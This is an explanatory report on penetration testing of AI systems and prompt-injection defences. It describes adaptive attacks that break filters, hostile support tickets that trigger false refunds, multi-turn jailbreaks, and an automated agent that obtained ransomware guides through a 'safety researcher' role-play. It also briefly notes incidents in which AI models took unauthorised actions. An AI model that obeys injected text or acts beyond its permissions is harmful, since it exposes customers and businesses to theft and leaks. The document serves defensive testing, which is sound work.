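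On a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded on every scenario. A retailer that relies on an automated test could therefore miss attacks that a patient person would find.

The researchers gave themselves advantages by setting no tight limit on computing power and, when attacking filters, by letting their search use the filter's confidence score, which a criminal usually could not see. Their success rates therefore show what a determined attacker might achieve, not how often a typical one would succeed. The best models of late 2026 would probably also do better than the older ones in these tests. All 12 defences tried to prevent or detect the deception, and none was a containment design, so their failure is not direct evidence about limits on a refund tool.

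Nasr and colleagues conclude that an evaluation can never prove a defence robust. It can only show that determined attempts to break the defence failed.

Later research has mostly supported them. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model that could see only the defended system's outputs, which removes the objection about confidence scores. Strong defences blocked almost everything at first and left the attacker with few successes to learn from, so the researchers changed the training to make it keep trying varied approaches and learn more from each success. They tested leading defences on 13 benchmarks and found them still vulnerable. Some developers of defences have also started using adaptive attacks in their own evaluations, as *PIPETTE* (2026) does.

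Test sets can also lose their value quickly. *Trident* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, resisted all 909 attacks in an AgentDojo test without any added defence. On a new test set, ReplanInject, 12.9% of attacks on the same model succeeded. The new tasks put the attacker's text inside material that the agent has to read to know what to do next, such as an email with a list of requests. A company that saw only the AgentDojo result would have badly misjudged the model's security.

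### Fewer rights and human approval

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access it needs, and only for as long as it needs it. David C recommends a simple version, in which a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is reading. The idea comes from a discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. The retailer's assistant, when handling a ticket, could then look up that customer's orders but nobody else's, whatever instructions the ticket contains.

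Limiting what an AI system can do inconveniences customers very little. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discuss a furniture retailer's chatbot that could be manipulated into returning another customer's order. The retailer could require a login before any return, or block access to other customers' data for the whole session. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect that a similar limit would not make a booking assistant less useful. The retailer must still set up and maintain the permissions, and employees must handle unusual cases, such as a wife returning a kettle that her husband ordered.

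An attacker can still misuse any permissions the system still has. If the refund tool allows up to £100 at a time, a dishonest customer might talk the assistant into several £90 refunds on one order. A good limit would also cap the number of refunds and their total value.

Official advice even questions whether organisations should deploy some agents at all. The Five Eyes guidance on agents, on the Australian Cyber Security Centre's website, advises organisations to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC considers an agent not ready to deploy if its owner cannot understand, monitor or contain what it does. The NCSC issued more advice in August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took actions that nobody had authorised. SC Media UK's *UK NCSC urges caution with autonomous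 AI agents* reports that the NCSC warned organisations not to rely solely on a model's built-in safeguards.

Many companies would rather keep the agent and have a person approve its important actions. The retailer could let the assistant prepare refunds and have an employee issue them. This can stop a false refund before any money moves, but it uses up some of the labour the assistant was supposed to save. It also depends on the employee's attention. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and that even a careful reviewer may miss data hidden in an email as invisible characters.

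*Trident* illustrates how tedious reviewing an agent's requests can be. Its agent asked for approval about once per task on ReplanInject, and only 6% to 9% of the requests were for an action the attacker wanted. A reviewer would therefore see more than ten ordinary requests for every dangerous one. No attack succeeded when the researchers assumed that the user rejected every dangerous request, and 3.4% to 4.8% succeeded when they assumed that the user approved everything. A real employee would fall somewhere in between, probably closer to the second case when tired.

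### Keeping untrusted text away from tools

A stronger remedy is to stop outside text from influencing which tools the agent uses. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that untrusted text an agent has read must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six ways to build agents that follow this principle, each of which makes the agent somewhat less flexible.

| Pattern | How it works | What it prevents | Cost or remaining gap |
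|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Results cannot influence later actions | It refuses useful requests that nobody foresaw |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside text | Outside text cannot add actions | The text can still change what an email says, and the model cannot revise its plan |
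| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a simple answer | One document cannot affect how the system handles another | Someone must choose the possible answers in advance |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another without tools reads outside text | Outside text never reaches the model that acts | The reading model can still return false or tampered text |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which then processes the outside text | Outside text cannot change the program | The program must allow for everything it will meet |
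| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's message before the model writes its answer | The message cannot shape the answer | The model cannot refer back to the customer's own words |

For example, a company might ask an agent to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. If the agent reads every file itself, instructions in one malicious file could make it send other documents to an attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model checks whether each file is an invoice and outputs only yes or no. An attacker can then at most get a malicious file classified as an invoice, which they could also do by sending a fake invoice.

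A support assistant is harder to protect in this way because its instructions come from customers. The furniture retailer could have the assistant carry out only requests that match an approved list. The assistant might then refuse a customer who wants to return a sofa but keep its cushions, because nobody had listed that request. A looser filter that only checks whether a message is about furniture would allow the request, but it would also allow a message that combined a furniture question with something forbidden.

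### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is the best-known design of this kind. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes how CaMeL works. Suppose an employee of the retailer asks an agent to send the courier's new delivery times to a manager, Priya. A planning model reads only that request and writes a short program to find the courier's email, extract the times and send them to Priya. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and extracts the times.

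An ordinary program called an interpreter then carries out the plan. It labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may read it. Before each action, it checks those labels against written rules, such as a ban on sending customer data outside the company. If the courier's email contains a hidden order to send the customer list elsewhere, the list isn't sent, because the plan has no such step. The email can still supply false delivery times, which Priya would receive.

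One drawback is the preparation required. The planning model must write its program before it receives any results, so it needs a description of what each tool will return. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, found that the tool descriptions in two standard test sets lacked this information and that the system could not be reasonably useful without it. The paper describes adding it as a modest job that a company does once for each environment.

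The loss of flexibility matters more. A fixed plan suits "send these times to Priya" but not "do what the caterer's email asks", because the agent has to read the email to find out what to do. *Trident* compared several designs on both kinds of task. FIDES, like CaMeL, labels data and restricts what untrusted data can influence. A newer version of FIDES can also ask the user to approve an action that its rules would block. Trident is the researchers' own design. The results below are for GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, and the attack success rates assume that the user approves every request.

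| Design | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | ReplanInject tasks completed under attack | Attack success on ReplanInject | Cost per ReplanInject task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.5% | 20.2% | 68.1% | $0.013 |
| CaMeL | 42.3% | 9.8% | 0.0% | $0.063 |
| FIDES without approvals | 25.8% | 5.1% | 0.1% | $0.032 |
| FIDES with approvals | 50.5% | 36.6% | 6.5% | $0.038 |
| Trident | 68.0% | 54.2% | 4.1% | $0.102 |

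CaMeL stopped every attack but completed about half as many ordinary tasks as the undefended agent. On ReplanInject it completed very few. In 574 of 1,215 runs it blocked a harmless action only because the action depended on untrusted text. The undefended agent also did badly on ReplanInject because the attacks kept diverting it from the user's task, so an agent without defences is not necessarily more useful when it is under attack.

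The Trident researchers designed ReplanInject themselves, and 43 of its 45 tasks leave part of the plan to the untrusted text, so it favours their design over CaMeL. The results also depend on the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, FIDES with approvals completed 84.5% of AgentDojo tasks, close to the undefended agent's 86.6%, and it beat Trident on ReplanInject.

Trident is flexible because it lets a little information from untrusted text reach its planning model. The planner never reads the email, but it can send a second model questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether the email contains an invoice. A third model writes rules for the task using only trusted information. An ordinary program checks every action against those rules and counts how many bits of information have reached the planner from untrusted text. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, so ten of them let an attacker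 choose among at most 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, courses of action. If the planner receives no such bits, the attacker cannot change what the agent does. The researchers proved this limit mathematically and checked the proof by computer.

Testing cannot provide that kind of guarantee, but the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. A typical ReplanInject run used 19 to 26 bits for answers alone, and even 19 bits allow more than 500,000 courses of action. *Trident* acknowledges that the limit on bits never took effect in the main tests. The protection came from hiding the text, from the rules and from user approval.

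Other work suggests that the loss of usefulness need not be permanent. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) presents GAAP, a system that tracks private data but lets the agent plan in several rounds. On AgentDojo, it was about as useful as an unprotected agent. The same paper notes that CaMeL completed no tasks on another test set, AgentDyn. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested fixed plans for agents that operate a computer through its screen and found them workable. Performance depended mainly on how well the planning model reasoned, so better models should reduce the loss. Tasks that depend on what the agent reads remained the main obstacle.

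Even in Trident, security restrictions caused few of the failures. The researchers read 48 failed runs and found only one that failed because the planner needed text that the system kept hidden. Most of the others came from ordinary mistakes, such as choosing the wrong record. With GPT-4.1, Trident cost about eight times as much per task as the undefended agent. A retailer might accept paying ten cents a task for refunds but not for questions about opening hours.

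### Limits need testing too

Testers can reasonably reply that people write the limits and can make mistakes. One of the 909 AgentDojo attacks on Trident succeeded with the model gpt-oss-120b. The attack asked the agent to visit a web page, which the researchers' rules allowed without approval for any task in that part of the test. The mathematical proof covered the program that enforces the rules, and that program worked correctly, but the rule was too permissive.

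Progent, another design in the comparison, updates its rules while the agent works. The model that writes the updates reads the results of the agent's tools, so an attacker can manipulate it into loosening the rules. Someone who reviewed only Progent's diagram would have missed this weakness. When the user approved every update, attacks on ReplanInject succeeded in 7.0% to 41.8% of runs, depending on the model.

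Ordinary limits fail as well. In EchoLeak, a browser rule meant to stop data from leaving allowed it out through an approved Microsoft service. The NVIDIA container flaw let programs escape the container that should have confined them. A containment design also relies on assumptions about the rest of the system. Trident depends on its list of approved suppliers being correct, so an attacker who could edit that list through an open database could add a bank account to it. A conventional penetration test is a good way to find that problem.

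A limit is easier to test than a model. A refund service with a £100 limit should reject a request for £101 however the ticket was worded, so a tester can check the limit by sending that request directly to the service. There are a limited number of tools, accounts and amounts to try. Someone testing the model has an unlimited number of sentences to try, and the same sentence may fail one day and work the next.

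Tests can also help developers build limits into an AI system. Zhu and Yang recorded the sequences of actions their automated attacks produced, then built a monitor that intervenes when an agent's behaviour starts to resemble one of them. The monitor cut attack success to near zero and preserved the agent's usefulness. However, Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences, and earlier tests of most of them had also shown attack success rates near zero. The monitor therefore needs to be tested by attackers who know how it works and are trying to get around it.

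### Where the two sides agree

Supporters of each method would also keep the other. David C puts design first but also recommends making injections harder and logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. An attacker will probably need several attempts, and the failed ones may show up in the logs. Nasr and colleagues would keep filters because these block some unsophisticated attacks, and they want more red teaming by people who know what defences are in place. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, recommends that companies deploying agents use isolation, least privilege and monitoring, and says developers still have work to do against prompt injection.

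Both sides can also accept that attackers will sometimes deceive the model. So while the retailer's testers should still measure how often a hostile ticket works, they should also assume that one has worked and see how much money they can take.

The main disagreement is over jobs where any limit strict enough to stop an attack would also make the agent useless. *Trident* argues that when an employee tells an agent to do whatever an email says, no set of rules can always distinguish what the employee wanted from what an attacker wrote. On its three tasks of this kind, attacks succeeded 14% to 28% of the time when the user approved everything. A company that trusts its tests might still give an agent such a job if a newer model had a low enough attack success rate. By David C's argument, a company that could not tolerate a single successful attack should not give the job to a language model.

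## How testing an AI system differs from testing a cloud application or a server

A tester who finds a flaw in a server can usually prove it by repeating the attack. An attack on a language model may work once and fail an hour later, even though nobody has changed the system. *Why the pentesting playbook doesn't fit* (2026), an introduction to AI testing by the security firm NVISO, argues that test suites fail on AI because they were designed for deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input.

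That is true of the model but not of every part of an AI deployment, because most of the parts are ordinary software. The retailer's refund service, for example, handles a given request the same way every time. Tests of servers, cloud applications and AI systems go through the same stages, but some stages differ much more than others.

| Stage | Server | Cloud application | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
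| Permission | Owner of the machines | Customer, within the cloud provider's rules | The same, plus the model provider's terms |
| Scope | Machines, networks, accounts | Code, interfaces, settings, cloud roles | All of these, plus instructions, documents, memory and tools |
| Reconnaissance | Open ports and software versions | Interfaces, logins, exposed storage | Every text the model reads and every tool it can call |
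| Typical weaknesses | Missing updates, weak passwords | Missing login checks, SQL injection, excessive permissions | Prompt injection, leaks through search, excessive permissions |
| Proof of success | Control of a machine or account | Access to forbidden data or actions | A forbidden action or disclosure, with a count of tries and successes |
| Severity | Technical severity and likely damage | The same | The same, plus success rate and how freely the system acts |
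| Repair | Update or new setting | Corrected code or permissions | Tighter limits on tools and data; new instructions or filters |
| Retest | Repeat the attack | Repeat the attack | Repeat the attack and variations of it many times |

### What carries over unchanged

Much of an AI test is conventional security testing. The OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to send forged tool requests directly to the access controls. If they find a flaw in a refund service this way, it is an ordinary software flaw that they can reproduce at will.

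Testers can also check parts of document search with conventional methods. They can query the search index directly with different customers' credentials and check that each customer sees only what the original systems would allow. According to the OWASP AI Exchange, an index that returns a forbidden passage fails the test even if the model doesn't use the passage, because the data has already left the place that protected it. Testers should also delete a document and check that it disappears from the index. The programs that open PDFs and office files need the same tests as they would in any other application.

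Agreeing the rules, protecting customers' data, writing the report and cleaning up afterwards all work as they do in other penetration tests. A company that already buys good cloud tests therefore has most of the procedure it needs.

### Permission from two suppliers

If the retailer owns its servers, it can authorise a test itself. On rented infrastructure, it also has to follow the provider's rules, which are fairly permissive. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lets customers run penetration tests on the resources in their own accounts without asking first. Microsoft no longer requires notice for tests on its Azure cloud, but an outside testing firm needs explicit written authorisation from the customer who owns the resources.

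The rules are stricter for services that the provider runs. AWS does not let customers test the services themselves, and its *Load and penetration testing* rules out customer penetration tests of its contact-centre product, Connect Customer. A retailer that ran its support desk on that product would have to rely on AWS's own tests of it. AWS also requires a request form for red team events but not for penetration tests. Its rules do not specify whether an AI red team exercise counts as a red team event or a penetration test, so the retailer should ask AWS.

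Testing an AI system may breach the model provider's terms, a problem that server tests do not have. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids bypassing its products' guardrails, including by prompt injection, without the company's prior authorisation. The policy separately exempts security tests by a system's owner from its ban on breaking into computer systems. The retailer owns the assistant but not the model inside it, and a test that submits a hostile ticket attacks both.

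Other providers' terms are similar. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards", although they permit model evaluation and OpenAI can grant exceptions to approved partners. AWS's AI policy (2025), which covers other companies' models that customers rent through AWS, bans intentional circumvention of safety filters and states no exception for testing.

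Microsoft's rules, by contrast, encourage testers to try to break out of an AI system's boundaries, including by bypassing restrictions in the system prompt, as long as they stay within their own part of Microsoft's cloud.

The retailer would be taking a risk if it assumed that the providers will tolerate attacks on its own chatbot. They may well do so, because they probably wrote the stricter terms with misuse in mind, but OpenAI and Anthropic both say that users who break their rules can lose access. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes automated checks on Bedrock, the service through which AWS rents out models. These checks look for breaches of AWS's terms and of the model provider's own policy, and no human reviews the text. They could therefore flag a batch of hostile test tickets without anyone noticing that the test was authorised. If the retailer tested from its live account,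 it might lose its real assistant during the working day. It should get written permission from the model provider and agree which account the testers will use.

### What testers of a rented model cannot inspect

In a white-box test of a web application, the customer can show the testers everything, including the code. The retailer rents its model, so it can offer a grey-box test at most. It can show the testers its system prompt, tools, permissions and logs, but it does not have the model's weights or training data. The testers are not allowed to try to get them either. Microsoft's rules prohibit extracting weights, model architectures, training code or training data, and OpenAI forbids customers to reverse engineer its services.

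Testers who can only send text to a model and study its replies cannot calculate from the model's internals which words to change in an attack, as Nasr and colleagues did in one of their methods. They also cannot search the training data for material that an attacker planted. The replies may reveal a weakness but will rarely show its cause.

Testers may also have to stop earlier than they would on the retailer's own servers. Microsoft bans any further use of a flaw once testers have proved it exists, such as collecting passwords or moving to other machines. The ban covers products and infrastructure that Microsoft owns or manages, but the rules are unclear about how it applies to a customer's own virtual machines. A team that wants to follow an attack from the ticket form to the order database should settle this before testing starts.

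### Finding the ways in

A server tester starts with a list of addresses and scans them for open ports. The equivalent for an AI system is a list of every place where outside text reaches the model. The retailer's list would include new tickets, old tickets that the search retrieves, product documents, linked web pages, and tool results.

Testers should then put a hostile document through the same route that a real one would take. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends first uploading the document and confirming that a realistic question retrieves it, then checking whether the model follows the instructions in it. Without the first step, the tester could not tell whether an attack failed because the model did not follow the instructions or because it never received them.

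The OWASP AI Exchange also recommends that testers check that each control works in normal use before they attack it. If the assistant sometimes refunds £120 to polite customers because it misapplies the policy, a £120 refund during an attack is weak evidence that the attack worked.

Testing an AI system needs to include long conversations, because single-message tests miss some failures. A model may refuse a request in the first message but comply by the tenth, after the attacker has rephrased it slightly each time.

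Scope is also harder to standardise. NetSPI, which sells penetration tests, worked with Microsoft on a framework for testing more than 70 products. It writes that Microsoft had found no established standard for AI tests and so could not set a scope, judge severity or be sure of good coverage. NetSPI has a reason to stress the problem it was hired to solve, but the OWASP AI Exchange's page gives two definitions of AI security testing, which suggests the problem is real.

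### Attacks that work only some of the time

The main technical difference is that a language model can respond differently to the same input. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Lempinen and colleagues tested nine models at their default temperatures, which ranged from 0.15 to 1.0. At the higher settings, the same ticket can easily produce a refusal on one try and a refund on the next. Some server flaws also produce inconsistent results, such as those that depend on two requests arriving at almost the same moment, but they are exceptions.

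Let *p* be the attack success rate, here the chance that one try succeeds. Each try then fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the tries are independent and *p* stays the same, the chance that all *k* tries fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

Suppose a hostile ticket works 1% of the time. A tester who sends it once will almost certainly see it fail. The chance of at least one success is about 18% after 20 tries, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. The same figures apply to an attacker, who may have much more time than the tester.

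Suppose testers try an attack 300 times and it fails every time. If its true success rate were 1%, 300 straight failures would happen only about 5% of the time, and at higher rates they would be even rarer. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%, though it may not be zero.

If *n* attacks all fail, the upper limit on the success rate is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, because (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> falls to 5% when *p* is close to 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It slightly overstates the limit for small samples. If a company types in twenty hostile tickets before launch and none succeeds, it has ruled out only success rates above about 14%.

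Testers need many attempts to rule out a low success rate. Suppose an attacker can send 200 tickets without anyone noticing, and the retailer wants the chance of even one success to be below 5%. The success rate per ticket would have to be below about 0.026%, and showing that with 95% confidence would take nearly 12,000 failures in a row. An automated tool could send that many tickets, but a person could not within an ordinary test. This is a strong argument for a refund limit that a tester can check directly.

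Results from small samples are just as uncertain when some attacks succeed. Lempinen and colleagues ran 25 attack scenarios against each of nine models. According to the automated judge, Qwen 3.5 failed in two scenarios (8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 25%) and Nemotron 3 Super failed in three (12%, with an interval of 4% to 30%). These intervals overlap too much for the test to be a reliable basis for choosing between the two models.

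### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success, but different attack texts have very different chances. If one of ten hostile tickets works 10% of the time and the other nine never work, the average success rate is 1%. Testers who send each ticket 30 times have about a 96% chance of seeing at least one success, while testers who pick one ticket at random and send it 300 times have only about a 10% chance. Testers should therefore vary the text as well as repeat it.

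Such a mixture of strong and weak attacks probably also explains why repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded less often than the formula predicts.

Attackers who adapt also break the assumption, because they read each refusal and change the next ticket, so the chance of success can rise from one try to the next. Nasr and colleagues broke the 12 defences they tested by adapting their attacks like this. The limit from the rule of three applies only to the kind of attack the testers used. If they sent 300 old attacks from a public list, the retailer can't rely on the limit for a new one.

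The system changes as well, so 300 failures in March are weak evidence about the model the retailer rents in April. Developers of conventional software can usually compare the old and new code to see which tests to repeat, but the retailer cannot compare two versions of a rented model this way.

The OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to report how often an attack worked instead of a single pass or fail. For instance, a tester might report that a hidden instruction in an old ticket caused a false refund in 7 of 200 fresh conversations, and name the model version and the permissions in place. The retailer could then repeat the test and compare the results.

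### Deciding whether an attack worked

A tester who gains an administrator's account on a server has clearly succeeded. With an AI system, a person or a program has to read the result and judge whether the attack worked, and each method leads to different errors.

Fixed rules are the cheapest way to check whether an attack succeeded. The testers can plant a fake customer record with an unusual phone number and search the assistant's answers for that number. A rule like this misses a leak if the model spells the number out in words. It may also count a refusal as a leak if the refusal repeats the number. Rules work much better for checking actions such as refunds, because the testers can check the refund ledger itself. The OWASP AI Exchange likewise says that checks further downstream are usually more effective than scanning the model's output.

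Human scorers can understand a paraphrase or a veiled threat, but they are slow and do not always agree. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners who create or evaluate the prompt collections that red teams use. They found that practitioners' professional backgrounds affect whether they treat the work as open exploration or as sorting answers into categories. They argue that practitioners define "harmful" through their choices of prompts, categories and measures, and often overlook who is using the system and in what context. For example, a scorer from outside the retailer may not know that its assistant can quote the returns policy to a stranger but should not quote a supplier's contract.

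The third method is to have a second language model judge the answers, which makes it possible to score thousands of them. The study by Lempinen and colleagues shows the judge's errors unusually clearly, because the researchers also read the results themselves. They used jailbreaks, prompts that try to get a model to break its safety rules. In each scenario the attacker pretended to be worried about someone else's crime. In one, a supposed teacher asked for help stopping students from making a fake passport, and gradually steered the model towards explaining how to make one.

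The researchers ran two versions of the 25 scenarios against nine models. In one, the attacker's messages came from a fixed script. In the other, a small language model rewrote each later message to fit the target's last reply. The researchers judged that the scripted attacks succeeded in 19 of 225 conversations and the adapted attacks in 108 of 225. This is further evidence that testing with fixed attacks can badly understate a weakness.

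The judge was another copy of the same small model, and its verdicts matched the researchers' on 92% of the adapted attacks. It did much worse on the scripted attacks, where it labelled 60 as successful, 44 of them wrongly, and missed three of the 19 real successes. Its labels gave a success rate of 27%, compared with the researchers' figure of 8%.

The judge raised false alarms on about 21% of harmless answers to the scripted attacks, compared with 10% on the adapted attacks. Real successes were also rarer with the scripted attacks, so false alarms made up a larger share of the successes it reported. That share will grow as models improve and fewer attacks succeed. If an attack works 1% of the time and the judge performs as well as it did on the adapted attacks, 1,000 tries would produce about nine correct reports and a hundred false ones.

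A larger model would probably be a better judge, but a person should still check every success it reports and a sample of the failures. A buyer who receives an attack success rate from a testing firm should ask who or what scored the attacks, and how often a person disagreed with the scores.

### Rating, repairing and retesting

For agents, the OWASP AI Exchange adds four considerations to the usual severity rating: how much the agent can do without approval, whether the effect lasts into later sessions, whether it can spread to other agents, and whether anyone can undo it.

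The rating should take the success rate into account but not depend on it alone. Suppose one hostile ticket makes the AI system issue a £5 voucher 30% of the time, and another makes it email the whole customer list to a stranger 0.5% of the time. The second is far more serious because the attacker needs it to work only once. The OWASP AI Exchange warns against dismissing such rare but damaging results. It also tells testers to assume that attackers already know the attacks in the test. Under that assumption, the likelihood of an indirect injection depends mostly on whether an attacker could plant the text unnoticed. This is easy in the retailer's case, since anyone can file a ticket.

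The retailer has the least control over repairs. An administrator can update an old program on a server, but the retailer can only change what surrounds the model. The report should say whether the repair is a firm limit, such as a cap in the refund service, or only a new prompt or filter that may make the attack work less often.

How testers should check a repair depends on the kind of repair. A single rejected request for £101 is good evidence that the limit works. But if a hostile ticket succeeds 2% of the time and the new prompt has no effect, there is still a 13% chance that the next 100 tries will all fail, which the retailer could easily mistake for a successful repair. To check the new prompt, the testers need to send the ticket several hundred times and also reword it, because a filter may recognise only the original wording.

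### Tools that automate the attacks

Several free tools automate the repetitive part of this work. Garak, from NVIDIA, sends many known attacks to a model and uses detectors to check the answers, much as a vulnerability scanner checks a server for known flaws. Microsoft's PyRIT can also send attacks over several turns of a conversation and convert an attack into another form, such as an image or a sound file. Promptfoo runs tests defined in a configuration file, so a company can repeat them after every change.

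Lempinen and colleagues summarise earlier criticism that Garak relies heavily on fixed attacks and has a high margin of error, and that PyRIT takes considerable skill to use, produces no formal report, and has fairly low success rates with single messages. Most tools of this kind also treat each run as a separate event instead of combining many runs into a rate. A clean result from one of them is therefore more like a clean vulnerability scan than a clean penetration test.

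Some developers now use an AI agent to run the tools that test AI systems. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) present one such agent from their company, Dreadnode, in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*. The tester describes a goal in ordinary English, and the agent chooses from more than 45 attack methods, 450 ways of transforming a prompt and 130 scoring methods. It then runs the attacks, grades the findings and writes them up.

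The main demonstration targeted Llama Scout, a model from Meta, and its goals included obtaining guides to deploying ransomware. The agent used Tree of Attacks with Pruning, a method in which a language model drafts several versions of an attack, drops the weak ones and develops the rest. About 85% of the attacks succeeded, and the testers wrote no code. The most severe result came from a prompt that got the model to play a "safety researcher".

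The 85% figure shows that an automated attacker can be effective against a model released in 2025. It provides little evidence about the retailer's risk, because the demonstration tested what a model will write for a malicious user, while the retailer is worried about what its assistant will do with a stranger's ticket. Dheekonda and colleagues also say that their agent reduces weeks of work to hours. That is plausible for assembling and running attacks, which is most of what the agent automates. A person still has to judge which failures matter more, for example that a false refund is more serious than a rude poem.

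### OWASP's AI Testing Guide

OWASP's top ten lists name risks, and its *AI Testing Guide* sets out 32 tests: 14 for the application, seven for the model, six for infrastructure and five for data. According to Hacker Noob Tips' *OWASP AI Testing Guide v1*, for each test the tester defines an objective, runs the test, interprets the response and recommends a remedy. The guide does not require a particular tool.

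The application tests most useful to the retailer cover direct and indirect prompt injection, leaks of sensitive data, limits on an agent's behaviour and disclosure of the system prompt. Others in the same group cover biased content, invented facts, toxic language and whether people rely on the system too much. These problems are reasonable to check for but are not break-ins, so a company that orders "a test to the OWASP guide" may pay for several days of work that its security team did not want.

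The six tests in the infrastructure group cover supply chain tampering, resource exhaustion, plugin boundaries, misuse of capabilities, poisoning during fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and theft of a model during development. None of them is specifically about missing operating system updates, open ports or excessive cloud permissions, so the guide supplements a server test but cannot replace one. The retailer also could not properly carry out some of the model tests, such as the one for poisoned training data, because only the provider has the data.

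Hacker Noob Tips calls the OWASP guide the industry's first open standard of its kind, but OWASP lists it as an incubator project, its label for early-stage work. The guide gives buyers a useful list of topics to discuss with a testing firm, but a completed checklist does not prove that a system is secure.

### Who can do the work

The OWASP AI Exchange says that teams testing agents need expertise in both AI and attacking computer systems. It says those testing document search also need knowledge of search engines, because many failures there come from lost access rules or badly configured document processing, which someone who only writes clever prompts would not find.

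Few people have all of these skills, but the stages can be divided fairly naturally among specialists. An experienced web tester can attack the refund service, the search index and the login system with little extra training. A cloud specialist can examine the assistant's roles and credentials. An AI specialist is most needed to write and adapt injections, and to decide how many times to repeat an attack before drawing a conclusion. That decision requires some basic statistics, which penetration testers have rarely needed before.

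The retailer's own staff also have to take part. Outside testers can show that the assistant gave a refund without a receipt in 12 of 200 tries, but only someone who knows the returns policy can tell them that such refunds are allowed for kettles under £20.

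## What test results show about the weakness of AI systems

Results from three firms that sell penetration tests suggest that an AI application is more likely than a web application to have a serious flaw, but less likely than a company's internal network. Each firm counts differently, so their numbers cannot be combined.

### Three firms, three ways of counting

The Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), which analyses more than 16,500 Cobalt tests, reports that 32% of findings from AI tests were high-risk, compared with 12% of findings across all tests. Some coverage, including CSO Online's *Pen tests show AI security flaws far more severe than legacy software* (2026), gives the overall figure as 13%. The previous edition, the Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025), gave 13%, so the article probably mixed up the two editions.

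CyberCX (2026) reports that half of its penetration tests of AI applications produced at least one severe finding, almost double the rate for web applications. The firm, which works mainly in Australia and New Zealand, classes findings as severe if they fall in its top two grades, critical and high.

BreachLock, the third firm, counts findings, as Cobalt does, but its main comparison uses only critical findings, the top grade. Its *Penetration Testing Intelligence Report* (2026) covers 4,970 tests. Critical findings made up 1.34% of all findings in cloud audits, 0.10% in web application tests and 0.04% in internal network tests. For AI systems, BreachLock gives the share of critical and high findings combined, 12.7%, which is not comparable with those three figures.

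The share of findings rated high risk can be misleading even within one firm. Suppose the retailer orders one test of its support assistant and another of its web shop. The assistant's testers report six findings, two of them high risk. The shop's testers report 16, two of them high risk and 14 minor, such as an outdated encryption setting. The high-risk share is 33% for the assistant and 12.5% for the shop, about the same gap as in Cobalt's data. But if the high-risk flaws could do equal damage, the two systems are equally dangerous. The gap would have disappeared if the shop's testers had left out ten minor findings.

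The assistant and the shop score the same on CyberCX's measure because each test produced at least one severe finding. A buyer could ask Cobalt for the average number of high-risk findings per test to find out whether AI systems have a greater number of serious flaws.

The same effect makes internal networks look very safe in BreachLock's figures. An internal test may cover hundreds of machines and report the same bad certificate on each one. BreachLock notes that large internal tests produce many such findings. Forty critical findings among 100,000 would be only 0.04% of the total, but an attacker might need just one of them.

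### Compared with web applications and internal networks

CyberCX's measure is better for comparing targets because minor findings do not dilute it. A third-party summary of its full report, *CyberCX 2026 Hack Report* (2026), gives the rate for each type of test. Active Directory, in the first row, is Microsoft's directory service.

| Type of test | Tests with a severe finding |
|---|---|
| Active Directory | 78% |
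| Internal network | 71% |
| AI application | 50% |
| AWS cloud settings | 33% |
| Web application | 26% |
| External network | 26% |
| Azure cloud settings | 14% |

Shadow AI Watch, which also read the report, gives the same figures for Active Directory, AI and web applications. The servers and directory services that support an AI deployment failed more often than the AI applications did, so AI systems are not the weakest target.

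The 71% for internal networks appears to be an average for 2023 to 2025. The rate for 2025 alone was 66.4%, which is closer to the AI figure but still higher.

CyberCX's AI sample may be small, since three older types of test make up about three-quarters of its work. If it had tested 40 AI applications and found severe flaws in 20, the true rate could be between 35% and 65%, which is well above the 26% for web applications and below the 78% for Active Directory. If it had found severe flaws in five of ten, the range would be 24% to 76%, too wide for a reliable comparison with web applications.

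A test is also more likely to find a severe flaw when it covers more machines. If each of 100 machines on a network independently had a 1% chance of a severe flaw, a test of all of them would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. A test of an AI system often covers a single application, so an AI application that fails half the time may be much weaker than a typical machine on a network that fails 71% of the time.

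Testers also start inside an internal network, which a real attacker would have to get into first. By contrast, anyone can send messages to the retailer's public assistant. Outsiders can usually reach web applications and external networks directly too, but AI applications had severe findings about twice as often as either.

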